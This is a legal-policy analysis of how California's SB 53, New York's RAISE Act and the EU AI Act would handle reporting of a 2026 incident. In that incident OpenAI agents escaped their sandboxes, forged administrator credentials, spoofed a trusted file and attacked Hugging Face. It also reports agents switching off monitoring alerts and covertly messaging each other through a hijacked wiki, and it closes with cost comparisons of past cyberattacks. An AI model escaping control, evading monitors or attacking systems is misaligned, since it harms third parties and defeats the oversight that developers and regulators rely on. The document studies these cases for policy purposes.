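The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its central term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the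 model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

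This definition does not require physical damage. The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes bank balances, cryptocurrency and valuable data. If a model acting alone stole $2 billion from banks through their computer systems, the theft would meet the harm threshold.

Other financial harm fits less easily. When a payment network goes down, shops lose sales, but it is doubtful that those lost sales count as a loss of property. Section 22757.16 expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity, which matters most for a market crash. The single-incident rule also means that a developer doesn't have to add up many small thefts, unless a court treats them all as one incident.

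So far the Act is fairly even-handed between digital and physical harm. It is much less so in its incident trigger, which covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify: nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale of the definition above | Doesn't qualify: the right kind of event, but far too small |
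| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify: nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguable |

The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control set no minimum severity for injuries and do not count financial losses. A developer would therefore have to report an escaped agent that caused one broken wrist, but not one that caused $900 million of losses and hurt nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the last row describes.

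Reporting deadlines follow the same pattern. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The usual 15-day deadline still applies if the imminent risk is of financial loss, even an enormous one.

Waiting for an injury before requiring a report of stolen weights makes little sense. A thief could copy a frontier model in an afternoon and use it for months before anyone came to harm. By the time the theft became reportable, the state would have lost its best chance to help contain it.

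The Act has other ways of keeping the state informed. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But these summaries cover what might happen, and need not mention a particular break-in.

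### Why OpenAI may not have had to report

KQED gave two reasons why the law didn't cover the break-in. Developers need to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The case for the evaluation exception is much weaker than the case for the injury requirement.

The break-in failed to meet the Act's loss-of-control trigger only because no one was injured. The Act doesn't define loss of control, but it is hard to see how the term could exclude hundreds of agents escaping their sandboxes and attacking another company for two and a half days. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". This trigger has no exception for evaluations, so if someone had been hurt, OpenAI could not have argued that it was only running a test.

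The incident probably doesn't meet the trigger for catastrophic risks that materialise, because the harm was too small. Two of the listed kinds of conduct seem to fit, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI might reply that its staff supplied some oversight by setting up the tests, though nobody directed the attack and the staff who might have stopped it didn't know about it. But nobody died, and the losses were nowhere near $1 billion. It would be a strained reading to say that the risk materialises as soon as an unsupervised cyberattack takes place, so that any resulting harm is enough, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

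The deception trigger is the part of the law that is open to argument. It requires neither injury nor loss, and it is the only trigger with an exception for evaluations. The exception covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym is instead meant to elicit attacks on the target software that each task supplies. OpenAI said that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. If so, the exception arguably doesn't apply. It also couldn't easily cover the message board's beginnings in May, when agents in training runs were looking for files they needed for ordinary tasks.

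An earlier case at Anthropic fits the exception better. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model in April to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found its own way to the wider internet. An evaluation plainly elicited the escape, since the researcher had asked for it, but nobody had asked the model to reach the wider internet.

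Even without the exception, the state would have to show that OpenAI's agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. The agents forged administrator credentials and, in one case, passed off their own file as a trusted one. The deception worked on OpenAI's computers, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough or a person must be misled. The state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own statement that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" would help prove this. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it never planned to release the main model, has since shut it down, and believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack.

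The public can't easily find out how OpenAI read the law, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records act. KQED cited a statement given to Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. That contact could include a report to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027.

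A wider reporting trigger would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report the suspicious activity it noticed on 27 June, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's network. The benefit would have come afterwards, when a state agency could see how often such failures happen and warn other developers.

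### How property loss dropped out of the trigger

Ten weeks before the Legislature passed SB 53, the bill had a broader trigger than the final law. Two analyses by the same committee, for hearings on 16 July and 11 September 2025, allow a comparison of the texts. The September version already contained the wording in the right-hand column below, which became law.

| | July 2025 text | Enacted text |
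|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding equity value |
| What a developer may add together | Harm from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Harm from one incident |
| Cyberattacks | A model carries one out or assists in one | A model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
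| Unauthorised access to weights | Always an incident | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | An incident outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

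The July 2025 text of the bill, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would very probably have made the break-in reportable, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents and Hugging Face's property had been damaged. That text set no minimum loss, so the cost of rebuilding a few servers would have been enough.

The lack of a minimum financial loss was also a weakness. A developer would have had to file a report whenever an agent evaded its controls and ran up a $50 cloud computing bill, and such reports could have overwhelmed a state office. Legislators could have set a minimum of, say, $1 million, but they removed financial loss from the trigger instead.

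The September analysis, also from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the change as reducing some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". This is accurate for stolen weights, where the July text required no harm, but misleading for loss of control, where the July text already required harm and the amendment only stopped counting financial harm.

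The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have let the law treat a long campaign of fraud, such as the hypothetical $300 billion of scams, as one event. The phrase "single incident" makes that much harder. The amendments also require that a model act with no meaningful human oversight, which excludes fraud that criminals closely direct, even when it is large and sudden.

Halving the casualty threshold went against developers, because it brought more physical disasters within the law. But the financial threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the ratio between the two doubled from $10 million to $20 million per death or serious injury.

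According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the equity exemption. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The July analysis summarises the general case against such laws, which is that the evidence on AI risk is still too thin to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation.

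The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Supporters presented it as a light-touch measure that would require developers to be open about catastrophic risks without telling them how to build models. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that it would make developers report "carefully defined" incidents while keeping California in the lead on innovation.

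Wiener also had to avoid another veto from Governor Gavin Newsom, who had rejected his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and that he and his colleagues had worked hard to write something meaningful that the governor would sign.

This history makes it unlikely that California legislators decided on principle that digital harm matters less. The July text counted digital harm in an incident trigger, and legislators dropped it in a compromise over how much developers would have to report.

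The Act's whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's Labor Code, have their own definition of a critical safety incident, and one of its triggers includes property loss. Under that trigger, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it results in death, bodily injury "or damage to, or loss of, property". A theft of weights that led only to financial loss would therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions but not under the Act's other definition.

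The difference may be left over from drafting, and it has little practical effect. The Labor Code definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the Act covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. That definition doesn't require the company to report anything. For loss of control, the whistleblower provisions require death or bodily injury, just as the reporting provisions do.

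### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Xinhua lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both older and more general than SB 53. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither requires bodily injury, so the state could sue over an event that fell outside the main triggers of its AI law.

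Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about its safety practices. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. SB 53 barely covers this kind of digital harm, because money spent on precautions isn't an injury and isn't obviously a loss of property.

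The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, most of these incidents came to light because the state opened an investigation, which included a subpoena on 30 September. The July 2025 text would have required OpenAI to report, within 15 days, any of the incidents that damaged someone's property.

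Some of the conduct in the complaint took place outside tests. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If such agents had hidden their activity in this way, the evaluation exception would not protect OpenAI, and the question would be whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

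The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single unreported incident under SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer OpenAI misled. The orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge could require it to change how it tests its models.

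OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone that since the break-in OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

Pusateri had a point about other laboratories. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September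 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which would make SB 53's deception trigger hard to apply. The other triggers wouldn't apply without an injury or a catastrophic loss. Several of the largest developers have had the same kind of accident within a few months, and SB 53 would have required them to report few, if any, of these accidents to the state.

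Changing this would take a new bill. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but gives it no mandate to revisit what counts as a critical safety incident. Wiener told KQED that he didn't consider the work finished, because AI keeps changing so fast, but KQED reported no proposal from him to put property loss back into the trigger.

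## How European and New York rules treat the same harms

California requires a developer to report a stolen or escaped model only if someone is injured. New York has copied that injury requirement but set a shorter deadline. Under the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, a developer should report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. However, the Act may not cover models that a developer is still testing, which could exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

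### The harms in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines "systemic risk" and "serious incident." The first term determines which dangers the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must look for and reduce, and the second determines what they must report.

A systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and it doesn't require a physical effect.

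A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is both serious and impossible to reverse;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Death always involves a physical effect, and environmental harm nearly always does. Violations of fundamental rights are the clearest example of harm that need not, because an illegal leak of personal data can breach those rights without harming anyone's health or finances. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a directive that covers banking and financial markets as well as energy and water, so an attack on payment software could qualify. But the disruption must be irreversible, which would probably exclude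 a week-long payment outage that engineers repaired.

Property is the item in the EU definition that applies least clearly to financial harm. SB 53 expressly covers intangible property, but the EU Act doesn't define "property", so it is unclear whether stolen bank balances count, and even more doubtful that lost sales do. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that many terms in the EU definition are vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised them. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems but not those involving general-purpose models.

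Still, the Act's threshold for harm is much lower than California's. One death is enough, and "serious harm to property" must mean well under $1 billion in damage. The phrase "directly or indirectly" also means that harm doesn't have to occur in one of a few listed ways.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. Most leading Western laboratories signed, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

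Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and consider a set of examples, including concentration of power and risks to economic security, privacy and democratic processes. Stelling and colleagues had scored almost every company close to zero on searching for unlisted risks, so this requirement goes beyond what most companies had promised voluntarily.

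The Code also treats speed differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the Code, a risk carries more weight if it moves fast or is hard to reverse, but it needs neither feature to qualify. The hypothetical $300 billion of scams would therefore not be excluded merely because the losses built up over three years. The scams could still be excluded because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and criminals can run many scams with older ones.

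The deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | First report due | Possible without a physical effect? | In the Act's own definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes | No |
| Death | 10 days | No | Yes |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Yes, if the harm is mental | Yes |
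| Breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to property | 15 days | Unclear | Yes |
| Serious harm to the environment | 15 days | Hardly ever | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

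A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a serious hack. The deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than as a ranking of harms, because an intruder may still be inside other people's systems and a quick warning can limit the damage.

So a serious breach is reportable even if no one is injured, though the legal basis is weaker than the five-day deadline suggests. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and Samwald and colleagues state that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A developer could argue that a breach becomes a serious incident only once it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. Many breaches would meet that test because they expose personal data. The theft of a model's weights would be a harder case if the thief had not yet used them, unless the copying itself seriously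 harmed the developer's property.

### The break-in and the research exemption

If these rules apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI should have reported it by 25 July, five days after it traced the intrusion to its own agents. The deadline was arguably earlier, because between 4 and 7 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of its internal software service. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due between 9 and 12 July, around when the agents were getting into Hugging Face.

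The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that data-protection law has its own reporting duty, which applies even without a human attacker. The duty arises only if the breach involved personal data, and it falls mainly on the organisation responsible for that data. A regulator would learn from such a report what Hugging Face had lost, but much less about why OpenAI's agents escaped.

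Whether the AI Act applies is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, sets out the case that it doesn't. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's main model in the break-in was unreleased and the test was internal, so Küsters concludes that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

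An accidental escape of AI agents onto the internet is hard to fit within the Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the law.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to fit within the exemption. Some of the agents ran on a version with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells. In the Code, references to a model generally cover its different versions, including those with few or no safety measures. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI can't easily treat the test version as a separate, unreleased product. Signatories also promised to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's preamble describes as including development before release. The Code is voluntary and can't widen the Act,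 but signing it makes it awkward for a company to claim that nobody expected it to monitor its internal tests.

The exemption therefore seems strong for the research model and considerably weaker for Sol. It is hard to defend as policy for either because, as Küsters notes, developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents in pre-release tests, whether through the Code, new guidance or a separate mechanism.

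Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The notification doesn't establish that the Act required one.

OpenAI has also reported an incident with much less harm. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm, and that none of the Code's deadlines obviously fits the case. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when it received it.

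The wiki shows a limit in the European approach, which counts many more kinds of harm than California's does but still mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. The Code uses "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risk, and may have to review their frameworks after one, but they don't have to report it separately to the AI Office.

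### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission first used them within weeks of the summer's incidents, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question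 was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Neither the inquiry nor the requests depend on how much damage the agents did.

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen also said the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. The lawyers who think the research exemption covers testing would disagree.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory relies on the developer's general duty to assess and reduce risk rather than on the late or missing incident report. It may be easier to bring a case on that basis, but the Commission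 would still have to deal with the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The European fine can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer has a financial reason to read the European law more cautiously than SB 53.

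### New York copies the injury requirement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

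The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The casualty threshold therefore fell to California's level of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the financial threshold stayed at $1 billion. The single-incident rule and the exemption for equity losses also apply.

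Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York developers will have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control.

For the Hugging Face break-in, that leaves only the deception trigger, and Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to prove would be a materially increased catastrophic risk. They also object more generally that a report is supposed to help the state find out whether an incident was dangerous, yet these laws require someone to establish much of that before a report is due.

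New York mainly shortened the reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The table below assumes that the European rules apply to the model and that the model hasn't deceived its developer.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped model causes one death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
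| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| An escaped model hacks a bank and steals $900 million | 5 days | No report | No report |
| An escaped model hacks a bank and steals $2 billion | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The two state laws treat the fourth event more strictly than the third only because the theft exceeds $1 billion. New York's shorter deadline makes no difference for the events in the middle two rows, because the law doesn't require anyone to report them.

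New York will receive some information by other routes. Large developers must send the state the same regular summaries of internal-use risk that California requires, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents. A developer may also satisfy New York's incident rules by following federal ones that the state regulator has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. If a designated federal rule counted financial loss or stolen weights without injury, a developer could follow this stricter rule instead of New York's trigger, but would have little reason to do so unless federal law already bound it.

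### How OpenAI combines the rules

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU requirements in one document. It serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

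OpenAI's Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework set very different thresholds for severe harm. The Governance Framework counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Even on the lowest reading of the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, its threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. A $5 billion theft by an AI model would therefore count as severe harm under the Governance Framework but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

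The figures come from California's SB 53, although SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths and OpenAI's sentence mentions only fatalities. OpenAI has also included California's single-incident rule in a document meant for Europe, where the definition of systemic risk has no such rule. But it introduces the figures with "including", so they are examples of severe harm and don't exclude other kinds.

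The much lower harm threshold has hardly lowered the capability thresholds. The Governance Framework's third tier for cyberattack repeats the Preparedness Framework's two conditions for Critical almost word for word, and its second tier for biology and chemistry matches the Preparedness Framework's High level. OpenAI probably can't tell an ability that would cause $1 billion of damage from one that would cause $200 billion, since either would consist of breaking into well-defended systems. The size of the harm threshold matters more in an incident trigger, where someone can add up the losses afterwards.

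European law has had a more visible effect on the list of risks. The Governance Framework covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI has not worked out tiers for manipulation, though it has for the other three risks, and it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release handles many of these risks better than testing it beforehand.

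The document also partly covers unreleased models. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the danger is that a model will get around oversight. That description fits the summer's incidents fairly well, whatever the Commission decides about the research exemption.

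## Cyberattacks and software failures with large losses

The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion of damage. Incidents involving ordinary software have exceeded that amount several times without AI involvement, usually through an attack and at least once by mistake. The better-measured cases include NotPetya in 2017, the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, and a series of ransomware attacks on hospitals and their suppliers. They give a fair idea of which digital disasters would meet the thresholds if an AI system had caused them.

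### NotPetya

NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer on its own. In June 2017 it spread from the update servers of a small Ukrainian software firm that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many businesses in the country. Any multinational with a Ukrainian office could be infected. Inside a company's network, the worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it into computers that had the fix. The British and American governments blamed Russia, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) recounts.

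The worm encrypted hard drives so that computers couldn't start. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the files back. Fortune (2017) reported that factories took weeks to recover because businesses had to replace the drives one at a time. According to Fortune (2018), the shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers, and ports closed around the world. FedEx's European subsidiary, TNT Express, still had trouble with its systems in September.

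It is hard to say whether this was physical damage. An encrypted drive is physically intact, and a technician can often wipe and reuse it, but the data on it is gone. The cranes, lorries and production lines still worked, but they stood idle because the computers that tracked what to load, ship or make had stopped.

The usual estimate of the total loss is $10 billion, and its origin is thin. The White House's public statement of February 2018 mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage", as Insurance Journal (2018) quotes it. The larger figure came out later, when Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed it to the journalist Andy Greenberg. It came without a public breakdown. Six of the biggest corporate victims reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion:

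| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelez (snacks) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129 million |

The other three-quarters of the $10 billion would have to come from smaller firms, public bodies and companies that never published a figure. Axios also cites an estimate from the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If ESET was measuring money, the two figures can't both be right, because the remaining 20% would be $2 billion, less than these six foreign companies lost. ESET's estimate is probably the share of infected machines that were in Ukraine.

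The company figures combine different kinds of loss and tend to grow over time. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reports that Merck initially counted $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in extra costs, little more than a third of its eventual total. The companies and their insurers bore most of the losses, and the insurers disputed some of the claims in court.

Economists can also estimate cyber losses from the top down. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, including losses that spread from the victims to firms they did business with. It based this estimate partly on how far companies' share prices fell after news of an attack. This is a sensible way to capture costs that companies are never billed for, but California couldn't use it to apply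 SB 53, which doesn't count a fall in the value of equity.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty configuration file. Their computers read the file, crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that couldn't start couldn't download the correction. In many cases somebody had to go to the machine and delete the file by hand.

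Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals depended on some of them. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the failure. Delta Air Lines, which was hit harder than its competitors, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million.

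Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion. The figure excludes Microsoft, small businesses, most public bodies and nearly everyone outside the United States. It comes from a model, and nobody has added up the actual losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the loss. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the rest because their contracts limited what they could claim from the company. When Delta demanded compensation, CrowdStrike replied that its liability was capped at a few million dollars.

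The update damaged nothing physical and destroyed hardly any data. Nearly all of the loss came from idle time and repair work, so the incident was close to a pure case of business interruption. Such losses are easy to overstate for the economy as a whole, because some of the revenue a company loses goes to its competitors, as when a Delta passenger switches to another airline.

### Change Healthcare and Synnovis

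In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare with ransomware. Its software sends bills from American hospitals and doctors to insurers. Many hospitals stopped getting paid, though they could still treat people and the attack broke no medical equipment. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, put its own cost for 2024 at $3.09 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. The response cost about $2.2 billion, and the disruption to business cost $867 million.

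UnitedHealth also lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers, which had repaid about half by the time the company reported its annual results. The loans stood in for payments that insurers still owed, so adding them to the loss would count the same disruption twice, but they show how far the strain spread beyond the company the criminals attacked. Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), a law firm's account, describes a cash problem for providers that rely on prompt payment to cover wages and supplies.

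Financial losses from a cyberattack can also reduce access to medical care. St. Margaret's Health, in Illinois, couldn't bill insurers after a ransomware attack in 2021. Two years later it planned to close its hospital in Spring Valley, and its chair blamed the attack, the pandemic and a staff shortage, according to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. No count of the attack's victims would include patients who then had to travel further for emergency care.

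The Change Healthcare attack also exposed the data of 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, by the company's final count. TechTarget reports that this figure may include some people twice. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not cover the exposure itself.

The attack on Synnovis cost far less money but did more visible bodily harm. Synnovis tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, and a criminal group called Qilin encrypted its files on 3 June 2024. Hospitals could no longer match blood to patients in the usual way, so they used type O for everyone, which led to a national shortage, according to The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*. Synnovis destroyed about 20,000 blood samples that had degraded before anyone could test them. These samples are the clearest example of tangible objects that the attack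 ruined, though they were worth very little as property.

By late September, the two worst-hit hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The computer systems for transfusions were restored in October.

Synnovis estimated its own loss at £32.7 million, more than seven times its profit in the previous year (Digital Health News, *Cyber attack cost Synnovis estimated £32.7m in 2024*, 2025). That figure excludes the hospitals' costs. One of the two trusts, Guy's and St Thomas', had a deficit of £38.4 million by August, against a planned £7 million, and named the attack as one of several causes. Nobody seems to have estimated the monetary cost of the delays to patients.

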